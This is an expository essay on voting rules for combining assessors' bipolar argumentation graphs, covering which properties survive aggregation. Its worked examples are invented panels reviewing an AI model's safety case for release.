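The table gives the main tests for a set S, following Chen's definitions. A ↠ B means that A makes a direct, supported or secondary attack on B.

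| Property of S | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict-free | No member attacks another, directly or indirectly | There are no A, B ∈ S with A ↠ B |
| Closed | S contains everything its members support | If A ∈ S and A ⇒ B, then B ∈ S |
| Admissible | S is conflict-free and answers every direct attack on its members | S is conflict-free, and if A ∈ S and C → A, then D → C for some D ∈ S |
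| Preferred | S is admissible and nobody can add to it without making it inadmissible | S is admissible, and no admissible set S′ has S ⊂ S′ |
| Stable | S is conflict-free and attacks everything outside it | S is conflict-free, and if B ∉ S, then A ↠ B for some A ∈ S |

Assessor 1 accepts T ⇒ U and U ⇒ L but not L ⇒ N. The set {T, G} is conflict-free, because no chain of arrows leads from the test score to an attack on the access restriction. It is not closed, because it leaves out U, which T supports, and L, which U supports. Adding both gives {T, U, L, G}, which is closed and still conflict-free. So Assessor 1 can accept the argument up to low risk and keep the restriction.

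However, {T, U, L, G} is not admissible, because N attacks G and nothing in the graph attacks N. The only preferred set is {T, U, L, N}, which is also stable. The same is true of the graphs of Assessors 2 and 3. This result is odd for Assessor 1, who may still want the restriction, but it follows because the tests depend only on the arrows and she has drawn none against N. A panel that applies these tests needs to make sure its members have written down their replies to objections as well as the objections.

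The assessors could easily fix this by agreeing that G also attacks N, because anyone who thinks the developer should limit access has a reason to reject unrestricted release. Assessor 1 would then have two preferred sets, {T, U, L, N} and {T, U, L, G}. Dickie (2023), in *Aggregating Bipolar Opinions by Arguing*, suggests thinking of preferred sets as the acceptable sides of a debate. In his example, one side holds that remote work raises productivity and the other that it lowers it, but both accept that it makes a significant difference. Assessor 1's two sides similarly agree about the test score and the low risk, and differ only about the restriction.

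Closedness rules out some incoherent sets that conflict-freeness allows. Suppose an assessor accepts both "the developer's testers never got past the safeguards" and "an outside team got past the safeguards in an hour". In her graph, the developer's result supports "the safeguards work" and the outside team's result attacks it. Neither result attacks the other, so on the deductive reading the pair can count as conflict-free. To close the set, she must add "the safeguards work", which the outside team's result attacks, so the set is no longer conflict-free.

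Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex have a separate test for this problem. They call a set "safe", in a sense unrelated to AI safety, if it never attacks a statement that it also contains or supports. Every safe set is conflict-free, and every set that is both conflict-free and closed is safe. Budán and colleagues explain that this gives three grades of admissibility. All three require the set to defend its members. The first also requires it to be conflict-free, the second requires it to be safe, and the third requires it to be both conflict-free and closed. Two assessors using different grades could get different answers from identical graphs, so a panel should choose a grade before it looks at the results.

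### One notation for several meanings

Suppose all three assessors draw an arrow from E, "the testers made a serious effort", to R, "the score is reliable". Two of them mean that effort is enough for reliability, but the third means only that reliability requires effort. Counting the arrows gives three votes for E ⇒ R, so the support appears unanimous, even though the third assessor has not agreed that effort is enough. Dickie argues that any vote on such graphs is invalid, because the same arrow can mean something different in each.

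Bipolar assumption-based argumentation, or Bipolar ABA, solves this by replacing arrows with rules. Čyras, Schulz and Toni (2017) introduced it in *Capturing Bipolar Argumentation in Non-flat Assumption-Based Argumentation*, and Lauren, Belardinelli and Toni (2021), in *Aggregating Bipolar Opinions (With Appendix)*, applied voting rules to it. A framework is a quadruple ⟨𝓛, 𝓡, 𝓐, ¯⟩:

- 𝓛 is a language, meaning a set of sentences.
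- 𝓐 is the set of assumptions, which are the statements an assessor may accept or reject.
- The bar gives each assumption a contrary, so that Ḡ is the contrary of G.
- 𝓡 is a set of rules, each with one assumption on the right and either an assumption or a contrary on the left.

A rule L ← U means that anyone who accepts U must accept L. The deductive reading of "U supports L" is therefore L ← U. The necessary reading is U ← L, because on that reading accepting L requires accepting U. An attack of N on G becomes Ḡ ← N.

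In the dispute about testing effort, the panel would now count two votes for R ← E and one for E ← R. Requiring a majority would keep R ← E, while requiring unanimity would keep neither rule. If one vote were enough, the panel would keep both rules and so treat effort as both necessary and sufficient for reliability, which none of the assessors believes. The notation shows what the assessors disagree about, but it cannot prevent a vote from combining their views into a new one.

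Čyras and colleagues show that Bipolar ABA reproduces the admissible and preferred sets of several earlier approaches, including those for deductive and necessary support. They do not list evidential support, so a panel that wanted every claim to rest on a test record would need another way to enforce this.

Supported attacks also follow automatically from the rules, because an assumption α attacks β if a chain of rules leads from α to the contrary of β. For instance, L attacks G if the rules include N ← L and Ḡ ← N. With rules, an admissible set must be closed as well as conflict-free, and it only has to defend against closed attackers. A preferred set is still a largest admissible set.

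The restriction to closed attackers matches an ordinary way of replying to an objection. Suppose a developer claims that nobody has got past the safeguards on its latest version, and a critic objects that an outside team did so last week. The objection commits the critic to the claim that the outside team had access to that version. If the developer replies that only employees have had access, it attacks a claim the critic must accept, and so answers the objection. In *Non-flat ABA Is an Instance of Bipolar Argumentation*, Ulbricht, Potyka and colleagues use the same idea of defence for graphs with deductive support, but they count only direct attacks when deciding whether a set is conflict-free.

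Each rule in Bipolar ABA has exactly one premise, which is a serious limitation for safety cases. Barrett and colleagues' example of taking a model offline within seven days needs three sub-claims together, one for each stage of the response. Bipolar ABA can use three necessary supports to express that the conclusion requires each sub-claim, but it cannot express that the three together are enough. Ulbricht and colleagues work with general assumption-based argumentation, where a rule can have several premises. A panel using Bipolar ABA could instead treat "all three stages finish on time" as one statement, but no rule could derive that statement from the assessors' views on the separate stages.

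### Rules for the vote

An aggregation rule takes the assessors' graphs and returns one graph for the panel. The main works differ in which arrows the assessors vote on. Chen and Endriss (2017), in *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, combine views about attacks. Chen's later work treats the attacks as agreed and combines views about supports. Lauren and colleagues combine sets of Bipolar ABA rules, so they can combine views about attacks and supports at once. In a project that two of them supervised, Dickie found errors in their results about what voting preserves, but uses the same definitions of the voting rules.

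The simplest of these are quota rules, which keep an arrow if at least q assessors accept it. The rule is called nomination if q = 1 and unanimity if q equals the number of assessors, n. Majority voting is the quota rule that keeps an arrow if more than half the panel accepts it.

Chen and Endriss, like Lauren and colleagues, define a "strict majority" as n/2 rounded up. On a panel of three this is two votes, but on a panel of six, the size of the team that reviewed DeepMind's case, it is only three, so an evenly split panel would keep the arrow. They also define a "weak majority" as n/2 rounded down, which on a panel of three is one vote, the same as nomination. A panel that wants more than half its members to agree should write down the number of votes required.

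A veto rule keeps an arrow if and only if every member of a specified subgroup accepts it. If the subgroup is the whole panel, the rule is unanimity. If the subgroup has one member, the rule is a dictatorship, and the panel's graph is a copy of that member's graph.

The subgroup has more power than the word "veto" suggests. If two assessors on a panel of ten share the veto and both accept an arrow, the panel keeps it even if the other eight reject it. Chen and Endriss call such rules unattractive because they exclude everyone else from the decision. They prefer mixed rules, sometimes called qualified majority rules, which require both a quota and the agreement of certain members. These rules still give some members more influence than others. Lauren and colleagues accept that veto rules are unfair but think they are sometimes necessary to avoid conflicts.

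Unequal voting power is easier to justify on a safety panel than in most elections, because assessors differ in expertise, as the members of DeepMind's review team did. A panel might reasonably let its only expert on cyberattacks block an inference about cyberattacks. Letting that expert also force the inference through seems harder to justify, which is an argument for a mixed rule over a pure veto.

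Researchers compare voting rules by checking them against conditions, or axioms, that a fair or sensible rule might satisfy. Six of these recur in this work:

| Axiom | What it requires | A procedure that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | The panel keeps every arrow that all assessors accept | The chair deletes an arrow despite full agreement |
| Grounded | The panel adds no arrow that nobody proposed | The chair inserts a compromise of her own |
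| Anonymous | Swapping the assessors' votes among them changes nothing | Only the senior assessor's refusal blocks an arrow |
| Neutral | If exactly the same assessors accept two arrows, the panel treats both alike | An attack needs one vote but a support needs three |
| Independent | The decision on an arrow depends only on who accepts that arrow | The panel drops an arrow because it completes an awkward line of support |
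| Monotonic | An extra vote for an arrow never causes the panel to drop it | The panel keeps only arrows with exactly two votes |

According to Dickie, every quota rule and every veto rule is unanimous, grounded, neutral, independent and monotonic, and quota rules are also anonymous. A veto rule that gives only some assessors a veto is not anonymous, because the result depends on who casts each vote.

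Some of these axioms are more desirable for a safety panel than others. It would be hard to defend a rule that dropped an arrow because it had gained a vote. Neutrality is more open to question, because a panel may have good reasons to make it easier to raise an objection than to approve an inference. Independence keeps the procedure simple and stops a chair from adjusting individual results to suit the conclusion, but it also means that the panel never checks whether the arrows it keeps make sense together. The last of the four conditions in List and Pettit's theorem combines neutrality and independence.

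### The vote on the five statements

The invented case has the same structure as an example in Chen's *Collective Argumentation*, in which three agents vote on supports between statements labelled A to E. As Bipolar ABA rules, on the deductive reading, the assessors' views are:

- Assessor 1: U ← T, L ← U, Ḡ ← N
- Assessor 2: L ← U, N ← L, Ḡ ← N
- Assessor 3: U ← T, N ← L, Ḡ ← N

Each assessor can hold both T and G without conflict. None of them can reach N from T, so none has to treat the test score as a reason against restricting access.

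Suppose the panel votes by majority. Every disputed rule has two of the three votes, so the panel keeps them all. In the panel's graph, anyone who accepts T must then accept U, L and N in turn, and N attacks G. This is a supported attack from T on G, so the panel's graph doesn't allow anyone to accept both the test score and the restriction, although every assessor's own graph does.

The result depends heavily on the voting rule:

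| Rule | Supports the panel keeps | Are T and G free of conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination (q = 1) | T ⇒ U, U ⇒ L, L ⇒ N | No |
| Majority (q = 2) | T ⇒ U, U ⇒ L, L ⇒ N | No |
| Unanimity (q = 3) | None | Yes |
| Joint veto for Assessors 1 and 2 | U ⇒ L | Yes |
| Dictatorship of Assessor 1 | T ⇒ U, U ⇒ L | Yes |

The panel keeps the attack N → G in every row, because all three assessors accept it.

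As in the doctrinal paradox, a different majority supports each of the three steps, and no assessor accepts all of them. A developer could truthfully report that each step of its argument for unrestricted release had majority support, even though every assessor thought the argument failed.

Unanimity avoids the conflict but removes every inference from the developer's case, leaving a test score and four other statements that do not depend on it. The panel can accept both T and G, but it has no shared reason to think the score shows anything about risk. The developer would learn little from this, since the panel's graph would look the same if all three assessors had rejected every step.

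The joint veto keeps only U ⇒ L, because this is the only support that Assessors 1 and 2 both accept. Assessor 3 rejects it but has no influence on the result. A joint veto for Assessors 1 and 3 would keep only T ⇒ U, and one for Assessors 2 and 3 would keep only L ⇒ N. All three versions avoid the conflict between T and G, but they leave the developer with different work, so it would matter a great deal who holds the veto.

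A mixed rule that requires two votes and also gives Assessor 1 a veto does better here. It keeps T ⇒ U and U ⇒ L but drops L ⇒ N, so the argument reaches low risk but not unrestricted release. A dictatorship by Assessor 1 would give the same outcome on these votes, but under the mixed rule Assessor 1 could not keep an arrow that both colleagues rejected.

The conflict is more damaging if G also attacks N. Each assessor then has a preferred set that contains both T and G: {T, U, L, G} for Assessor 1, {T, G} for Assessor 2 and {T, U, G} for Assessor 3. Under majority voting, however, the panel's two preferred sets are {T, U, L, N} and {G}. The panel can therefore keep the access restriction (G) only if it stops accepting the test score (T), even though no assessor disputes that score.

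The result also depends on what the assessors mean by support. If they all meant necessary support, the majority's rules would be T ← U, U ← L, L ← N and Ḡ ← N. Accepting N would then commit the panel to L, U and T, but accepting T would commit it to nothing further, so the test score and the restriction would be compatible. Before a panel announces that its members' views lead to a conflict, it should check whether they meant that each statement was sufficient for the next or only necessary.

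### What the model takes for granted

These methods assume that all assessors start from the same list of statements. Lauren and colleagues also require them to share a language and contraries, so only their rules can differ. DeepMind's reviewers, by contrast, started from separate lists of doubts. A panel like theirs would have to merge its members' lists and ask everyone to consider the additions before voting on arrows. Whoever prepares the list would have considerable influence, because a doubt left off it cannot attack any statement.

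Assessors who share a list of statements also need to agree on what the statements mean. If they defined "severe harm" differently and voted on whether a test result supports "the model cannot cause severe harm", they would be voting on different claims. Bipolar ABA distinguishes between meanings of "support", but not between meanings of the statements themselves.

The assessors vote on arrows, not on whether the statements are true. If Assessor 2 came to doubt the test score, she could not vote against T. She would have to add a statement that attacks T, such as "the scoring script had a fault", and get enough votes for the attack. This has the advantage of making her give a reason. But assessors commonly find a claim unconvincing without knowing exactly what is wrong with it, and a panel could not record that directly.

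Each arrow is either present or absent, so these graphs cannot record judgements such as "uncertain" and "mostly agree", which appear in METR's reviews. An assessor who has rejected an arrow produces the same graph as one who never considered it, so a panel should at least ask its members to mark the arrows they have examined. The yes-or-no choice is particularly awkward for test evidence. DeepMind's reviewers thought the stealth tests only weakly confirmed the claim about deployment. On the deductive reading, drawing an arrow from those results to the claim would commit them to accepting the claim outright, while omitting it would treat the tests as irrelevant. To record their view, they would need an arrow with a strength attached, and the panel would need a way to combine strengths instead of a vote.

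## Which points of agreement survive the vote?

The majority vote on the five statements removed a point of agreement among all the assessors. Each of them could accept both the test score (T) and the access restriction (G) without conflict, but in the panel's graph T attacks G. Chen and Endriss, in *Preservation of Semantic Properties in Collective Argumentation*, note that people in a debate rarely agree about every arrow but may still agree at a higher level, for instance that a certain claim is acceptable. Ideally, a voting rule would keep such agreement even when the assessors reach it for different reasons, a property called preservation.

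Suppose n assessors accept the sets of arrows 𝓡₁, …, 𝓡ₙ, and an aggregation rule F turns these into the panel's set of arrows, F(𝓡₁, …, 𝓡ₙ). F preserves a property if the following holds for every set of statements S and every way the assessors might vote:

If S has the property in every assessor's graph, then S has the property in the panel's graph.

This test is strict, because one pattern of votes is enough to show that a rule fails it. A panel can't infer from a failure how often the problem would come up. A panel that has already voted doesn't need a theorem, since it can inspect its own graph, and Dickie wrote a program that computes the acceptable sets of a Bipolar ABA framework. The theorems are useful earlier, when somebody has to choose a voting rule without knowing what the votes will be.

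Preservation is also limited, because it protects only judgements that all the assessors share and does not stop the panel's graph from having properties that no assessor's graph has. As the invented case showed, requiring unanimity can preserve agreement simply by discarding every inference.

### Closed sets

If a set of statements is closed in every assessor's graph, the assessors agree that accepting those statements would not commit them to any others. In the invented case, the set containing "low risk" (L) and "no restrictions" (N) is closed in every graph.

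Chen shows that this kind of agreement is preserved by every grounded rule, meaning any rule that never adds an arrow nobody proposed. To see why, suppose that S is closed for every assessor but not for the panel. The panel's graph then contains a support A ⇒ B with A in S and B outside it. Since the rule is grounded, at least one assessor accepted A ⇒ B. So S was not closed for that assessor, which contradicts the assumption.

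The proof needs to consider only one arrow, because any longer chain of supports that starts inside S and ends outside it must include an arrow that leaves S, and that arrow alone shows that S isn't closed. The proof doesn't use attacks, so it holds whether or not the assessors agree about them. No quota rule or veto rule can break the guarantee, but a chair could break it by adding a compromise arrow of her own.

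### An error about conflict-free sets

In graphs that contain only attacks, agreement that a set is conflict-free survives the vote just as reliably, for the same reason. A conflict in such a graph is a single arrow between two members of the set, and the panel's graph can contain that arrow only if some assessor accepted it. *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* reports that "essentially all reasonable aggregation rules" preserve the property.

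Lauren and colleagues claimed in 2021 that this result carries over to Bipolar ABA, so that every quota rule and every veto rule preserves conflict-freeness. The vote on T and G has already shown that this is false for quota rules. A safety panel would want this guarantee, because without it a vote can set two claims against each other even when every member thinks they are compatible.

Their proof starts by supposing that two statements, α and β, are compatible for every assessor but that α attacks β in the panel's graph. The panel's graph must then contain a chain of arrows that leads from α through some supports to an attack on β. Every arrow in the chain had enough votes to pass. Lauren and colleagues infer that at least one assessor accepted the whole chain, and so must have seen the conflict. This step is faulty because different assessors may have accepted different arrows, with no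 one accepting them all. The doctrinal paradox arises for the same reason.

Dickie refutes the theorem with an example that has four statements and three assessors. Put in terms of a safety case, the statements might be:

- W: the outside testers had only two weeks.
- M: the testers missed some of what the model can do.
- D: the test score understates the danger.
- F: the safeguards are strong enough for release.

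| | W supports M | M supports D | D attacks F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor 1 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Assessor 2 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Assessor 3 | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Majority | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |

Assessor 1 thinks two weeks was long enough. Assessor 2 thinks the safeguards would hold even if the model were more dangerous than the score suggests. Assessor 3 thinks that whatever the testers missed was probably harmless. So they all think, for different reasons, that the testers' short visit is compatible with the claim that the safeguards are strong enough. Under majority voting, however, anyone who accepts W must also accept M and D, and D attacks F. As a result, the length of the visit counts against the safeguards, an objection none of the assessors would make.

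In the invented case about release, the assessors agree about the attack and dispute only the supports. In Dickie's example they dispute the attack as well, so agreeing on the attacks in advance neither causes the problem nor solves it. The invented case is modelled on an example that Chen published in the same year as the mistaken theorem. Chen also mentions the work of Lauren and colleagues, but does not point out that the two contradict each other.

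The proof that Lauren and colleagues gave for closed sets contains the same faulty step, but the theorem is true, and Dickie repaired the proof by following the chain one arrow at a time. Several later theorems in their paper relied on the claim about conflict-freeness, however, and some of those needed new statements as well as new proofs. Dickie and the three original authors have since published a journal article with Antonio Rago. *Aggregating bipolar opinions through bipolar assumption-based argumentation* (2025) proves positive and negative results for the same family of properties and applies them to a case study on treating long COVID. The article is a better source of exact bounds for a real panel than the conference paper or the student project.

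The 2021 claim still holds under veto rules. The panel keeps an arrow only if every veto holder accepts it, so any chain in the panel's graph is also in each veto holder's graph. The inference that fails under majority rule is therefore valid here, and also under the mixed rules described earlier, as long as one particular assessor can block any arrow. It can fail if each expert has a veto only within her own field, because a chain can pass through several fields, and each expert might accept the links in her own field but reject a link in another.

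### Repair by closing the set

Dickie offers two ways to restore the result for quota rules. One is to require that S be closed as well as conflict-free for every assessor. Every quota rule and every veto rule then preserves the conflict-freeness of S.

To see why, suppose that in the panel's graph a chain leads from one member of S to an attack on another. Closedness always survives the vote, so S is closed in the panel's graph and contains every statement along the chain. The last of these statements directly attacks a member of S. At least one assessor accepted that attack, so her own graph had a direct attack between two members of S, and S was not conflict-free for her.

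The vote on T and G shows how demanding the condition is. Assessor 1 can extend the pair to a closed set, {T, U, L, G}, without creating a conflict. Assessor 3 can do the same with {T, U, G}, and for Assessor 2 the pair is already closed. But no single set works for all three. A set that contains T and is closed for everyone must also contain U, L and N, because each step in the argument has the support of at least one assessor, and N attacks G in every assessor's graph. The assessors agree that T and G are compatible, but they disagree about what else someone who accepts both must believe. Dickie's first repair protects agreement about a whole position, but not agreement about two claims taken by themselves.

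It also depends on the deductive reading of support. Chen counts secondary attacks too, and a secondary attack on a member of S can pass through supporters of that member that lie outside S. Closing a set doesn't rule out these attacks, because it adds what the members support but not what supports them. Suppose three assessors agree that A attacks X, but each rejects a different link in the chain of support from X through Y and Z to B. The set {A, B} could be closed and conflict-free for all three. But each link has two of the three votes, so a majority vote would keep the whole chain, and A would then attack B.

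### Repair by raising the quota

Dickie's other repair leaves the set unchanged and raises the number of votes an arrow needs. Suppose six assessors vote on a chain of three arrows that would lead to a conflict. If the quota is four, two assessors can reject the first arrow, another two the second and the last two the third. Each arrow then passes with four votes, although nobody accepts all three. If the quota is five, the chain needs at least 15 votes to pass, but six assessors who each accept at most two arrows can cast only 12. So if the whole chain passes, at least one assessor must have accepted all of it and seen the conflict.

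The general condition is

q > n − n/E,

where q is the quota, n is the number of assessors, and E is the number of arrows in the longest chain that leads to a conflict. To find E, a panel puts every arrow that any assessor accepts into one graph, and counts only chains from which no arrow could be removed without removing the conflict. The reasoning is the same as with six assessors. A chain of E arrows that passes has at least E × q votes, which is an average of Eq/n per assessor. If that average is above E − 1, somebody must have accepted the entire chain. Shorter chains need a lower quota, so the longest one decides the matter.

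The bound cannot be improved without further information about the votes. Whenever q is at or below n − n/E, there are enough refusals to go round for every assessor to reject one link while each link still reaches the quota. The condition gives these minimum quotas:

| Arrows in the longest chain (E) | Panel of 3 | Panel of 6 | Panel of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
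| 4 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 10 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

If every conflict is a single arrow, one vote is enough, which agrees with the result for graphs that contain only attacks. If a conflict never involves more than one support followed by an attack, a bare majority is enough. Exactly half the panel is not enough, because with a quota of three on a panel of six, three assessors could pass the support while the other three passed the attack.

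If the chain has at least as many arrows as the panel has members, the quota must be unanimity, as in Dickie's example, where n and E are both 3. In the invented case the chain has four arrows, but all three assessors accept the attack at the end of it. An arrow that everybody accepts can be left out of the count, because anyone who accepts all the disputed arrows also accepts that one. Leaving it out doesn't change the quota for three assessors, but it would lower the quota for a panel of ten from eight to seven.

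A panel can't calculate E until its members have drawn their graphs, and a chair who sets the quota after seeing the graphs has considerable power over the result. The panel can avoid this by using the number of statements in place of E, since a chain with no redundant arrows can't have more arrows than there are statements. The resulting quota is safe but often higher than necessary.

Breaking a safety case's argument into small, explicit steps makes it easier to review, but each extra step can lengthen the chain, and under this condition a longer chain needs a higher quota. On a panel of six, any chain of six or more arrows would require unanimity, so one doubtful assessor could delete any inference.

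### Sets that answer their objections

If a set of arguments is admissible for every assessor, they all think it withstands the objections they know of. Whether the set is still admissible after a vote depends on what the assessors disagree about and on what counts as answering an objection.

Chen's assessors accept the same attacks and differ only about supports. In his model, a set answers an objection only if one of its members directly attacks that objection. All the assessors therefore see the same direct objections and the same answers, and a vote on supports cannot remove either. The only remaining risk is that the vote creates a new conflict inside the set. Unanimity rules this out because every support it keeps was already in every assessor's graph, so Chen finds that it preserves admissibility. This holds whether the set must be merely conflict-free or also "safe", a stricter test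 from Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex. It also holds if the set must be closed, because every grounded rule preserves closure.

The invented case is an example if the assessors agree that N and G attack each other. The set {T, G} is then conflict-free for all three assessors, and G defends it against the attack from N, so the set is admissible for everyone on Chen's least demanding definition. It stays admissible under unanimity, but not under a majority vote, which creates the attack from T.

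In Bipolar ABA the assessors can disagree about attacks too, and Dickie shows that a vote can then keep an objection while losing every answer to it. Two assessors are enough. Take the earlier dispute about whether an outside team had got past a model's safeguards, and reduce it to three statements:

- C: only employees have used this version of the model.
- O: an outside team got past this version's safeguards.
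- P: an outside team had access to this version.

| | Assessor 1 | Assessor 2 | Panel (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| O attacks C | Accepts | Accepts | Keeps |
| O supports P | Accepts | Accepts | Keeps |
| C attacks O | Accepts | Rejects | Drops |
| C attacks P | Rejects | Accepts | Drops |

Both assessors accept that O is an objection to C, and that anyone who makes it must also accept P. Assessor 1 thinks C answers the objection directly, because if only employees have used the model, the outside team did not beat its safeguards. Assessor 2 thinks a record of who used the model doesn't by itself show what anyone did with it, but does count against P. Since the objector must accept P, this also answers the objection. So {C} is admissible for both assessors. In the panel's graph, however, the objection has two votes and each answer has only one, so C has no defence, although both assessors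 think it has a good one.

The example extends to a panel of any size and any quota above one. Suppose the panel has ten assessors and a quota of six. Five give the first answer, one gives the second, and the other four draw no arrows between these statements. The objection passes with six votes, although all six voters think it fails. The same happens under a veto rule if two veto holders give different answers.

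The problem can also arise in graphs that contain only attacks. D might attack A, and the assessors might disagree about whether A or another member of the set attacks D in return. *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* shows that no quota above one always preserves admissibility in such graphs.

Even if the assessors agree on every attack, the panel can be left without an answer to an objection that each of them can answer. This can happen if attacking something an objection implies counts as answering it. Suppose both assessors agree that O attacks C, and that C attacks both the statement that an outsider had an account and the statement that an outsider had a copy of the model. One assessor thinks O implies that an outsider had an account, and the other thinks it implies that an outsider had a copy. Each can answer O, but under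 unanimity the panel drops both implications, and both answers with them. This doesn't contradict Chen's theorem, because in his model an answer has to attack the objection itself. To rely on the theorem, a panel would have to accept Chen's definition of an answer as well as agree on every attack.

### Why nomination keeps the answers

Lauren and colleagues claimed that nomination, which keeps any arrow with at least one vote, is the only quota rule that preserves admissibility when there are four or more statements. They also claimed that every quota rule and veto rule preserves it when there are three or fewer. Dickie's example has three statements, so it refutes the second claim. The corrected results are that nomination is the only quota rule that preserves admissibility when there are three or more statements, and that every quota rule and veto rule preserves it when there are one or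 two. With two statements, there is only one possible objection and one possible answer, so everybody who accepts the objection also accepts the answer, and the answer gets at least as many votes.

Nomination works because it keeps every assessor's arrows. If an objection to S appears in the panel's graph, its last arrow, the one that directly attacks a member of S, came from some assessor. Since S was admissible for her, her graph also contains an answer, which attacks either the statement at the start of that arrow or something that statement supports. The panel's graph keeps her arrows, so it contains her answer too. Dickie's written proof covers only answers of the first kind and omits the kind on which the counterexample depends, but the theorem still holds because the argument given here covers both.

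The drawback of nomination is that a single assessor can put any inference or objection into the panel's graph. In the invented case, nomination sets T against G just as a majority does. Admissible sets avoid this problem because Bipolar ABA requires them to be closed and Dickie's first repair covers closed sets, but a pair of claims like T and G is not protected in this way.

A panel considering three or more statements therefore cannot choose a single quota that is guaranteed to protect both admissible sets and the compatibility of any two claims. Protecting admissible sets requires a quota of one, but protecting compatibility requires a quota above n − n/E, which is more than one whenever a conflict can pass through a support.

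A panel can avoid some of these losses without changing the quota. Both assessors in the example had an answer to the objection, but neither had endorsed the other's. If the panel had listed the two answers and asked each assessor about both, Assessor 1 might well have agreed that C also counts against P, and that answer would have passed. Asking assessors to consider each other's answers before the vote doesn't guarantee agreement, but it prevents a defence from failing merely because different people wrote down different parts of it.

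### Safe sets and set-stable sets

A safe set never attacks a statement that it also contains or supports. Chen shows that unanimity preserves safety. He derives this from his results on closed and conflict-free sets, so strictly his proof covers only safe sets that are also closed, but a direct argument works for all safe sets. If a set attacked something it supports in the panel's graph, every assessor would have voted for every arrow involved, so the set would have been unsafe for each of them. A majority vote does not guarantee this. In the invented case, {T, G} is safe for all three assessors but unsafe for the panel, because T attacks G in the panel's graph.

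Set-stability is a much stronger requirement. A set-stable set is closed and conflict-free, and for every statement outside it, the set attacks either that statement or something the statement supports. Assessors who agree that a set is set-stable therefore agree on a position that counters every other claim under discussion.

Nomination preserves set-stability in Bipolar ABA. The set stays closed and conflict-free, and because nomination keeps every arrow, it keeps each attack on a statement outside the set. Higher quotas can fail as they do for admissible sets. Suppose two assessors both think C attacks P. One also thinks C attacks O, while the other thinks O supports P, so that rejecting P means rejecting O. {C} is set-stable for both. If the panel requires two votes, it keeps only the attack on P. Its graph then gives no reason to reject O, so {C} is no longer set-stable.

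Lauren and colleagues state that nomination is the only quota rule that preserves set-stable sets. This is right if the number of statements is unlimited, because each assessor can then have a different way of dealing with the same outside statement, and each way gets only one vote. If the list of statements is short and the panel is large, a low quota can still preserve these sets, because there are too few ways for each assessor to have a different one, so several must share. Dickie's more specific result is that with at least five statements, no quota above half the panel preserves set-stable sets.

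Chen's version of the idea, a stable set, is harder to preserve. It doesn't have to be closed, and it can attack outside statements through chains of disputed supports. Keeping too many supports can create a conflict inside the set, and keeping too few can leave an outside statement unattacked. Chen proves that, with five or more statements, dictatorships are the only unanimous, grounded, neutral and independent rules that preserve stable sets. Preferred and complete sets, the acceptability of a single claim, and structural properties such as the absence of cycles are also hard to preserve.

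The table below lists the guarantees. The Bipolar ABA rows assume that the assessors have written their supports as rules, and that a conflict is a chain of those rules ending in an attack.

| Property that every assessor's graph gives the set | What the assessors may disagree about | Rules that preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Supports and attacks | Every grounded rule |
| Conflict-free, in a graph with no supports | Attacks | Every grounded rule |
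| Conflict-free and closed, in Bipolar ABA | Supports and attacks | Every quota rule and every veto rule |
| Conflict-free but perhaps not closed, in Bipolar ABA | Supports and attacks | Quota rules with q > n − n/E; any rule that lets one particular assessor block every arrow |
| Conflict-free or safe, counting secondary attacks | Supports | Unanimity |
| Admissible, where an answer must attack the objection itself | Supports | Unanimity |
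| Admissible, in Bipolar ABA, with one or two statements | Supports and attacks | Every quota rule and every veto rule |
| Admissible, in Bipolar ABA, with three or more statements | Supports and attacks | Nomination, alone among quota rules |
| Set-stable, in Bipolar ABA | Supports and attacks | Nomination; no quota above n/2 once there are five statements |
| Stable in Chen's sense, with five or more statements | Supports | Only dictatorship, among unanimous, grounded, neutral and independent rules |

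## Why can a vote lose a claim that every assessor accepts?

In the invented case about releasing a model, a majority vote put the test score and the access restriction in conflict. If N and G attack each other, the panel can still accept either claim on its own. Some votes do more damage, because they leave the panel's graph with no acceptable position that includes a claim every assessor accepts.

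A claim is acceptable if it belongs to at least one extension, such as a preferred set. Chen and Endriss studied which voting rules always preserve agreement that a claim is acceptable, in graphs that contain only attacks. They proved that, with four or more statements, the only unanimous, grounded, neutral and independent rules that do so are dictatorships, which copy one member's graph. Quota rules, veto rules and rules that combine the two all meet these four conditions, so any of them that is not a dictatorship can lose a claim that the whole panel accepts.

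The theorem holds for six semantics, including preferred and stable. The grounded extension is the most cautious of the six. To build it, an assessor accepts every statement that nothing attacks, adds every statement that the accepted ones defend, and repeats until there is nothing to add. (The name is unrelated to grounded voting rules.) In both of the failures described next, the lost claim is in every assessor's grounded extension but in no extension of the panel's graph under any of the six semantics, so the panel could not recover it by choosing a different one.

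### When the only answer is part of a cycle

Suppose three assessors are considering a filter that is meant to stop dangerous requests from reaching a model:

- A: the access log is complete.
- B: the filter blocks dangerous requests.
- C: outside contractors got dangerous requests past the filter.
- D: the contractors were using a discontinued version of the filter.

All three agree that A attacks C, because the log has no record of the contractors' session. They disagree about three other attacks.

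| | A attacks C | C attacks B | B attacks A | D attacks C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor 1 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Assessor 2 | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Assessor 3 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Majority | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Drops |

B attacks A because the filter has reported blocking several requests that do not appear in the access log, so anyone who trusts the filter has a reason to think the log has gaps. Assessor 1 rejects this attack because she thinks the developer stored those requests elsewhere. Assessor 2 thinks a few successes by contractors don't show that the filter fails in general. Only Assessor 3 thinks it matters that the contractors had a discontinued version.

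Each assessor can accept that the filter works. Assessor 1 treats the contractors' claim as an objection, but the access log answers it and nothing attacks the log. Assessor 2 sees no objection. Assessor 3 thinks the filter's own reports discredit the log, but she can answer the contractors with D instead.

The panel's graph keeps the objection but loses Assessor 3's answer to it. The only remaining answer to C is the access log, which B attacks. Anyone who accepts B therefore has to rely on the log, even though B gives them a reason to reject it. A attacks C, C attacks B and B attacks A, so none of the three is acceptable. The panel can accept that the contractors used a discontinued version, but it can't accept that the filter works, which is the only claim about the filter that all its members believed.

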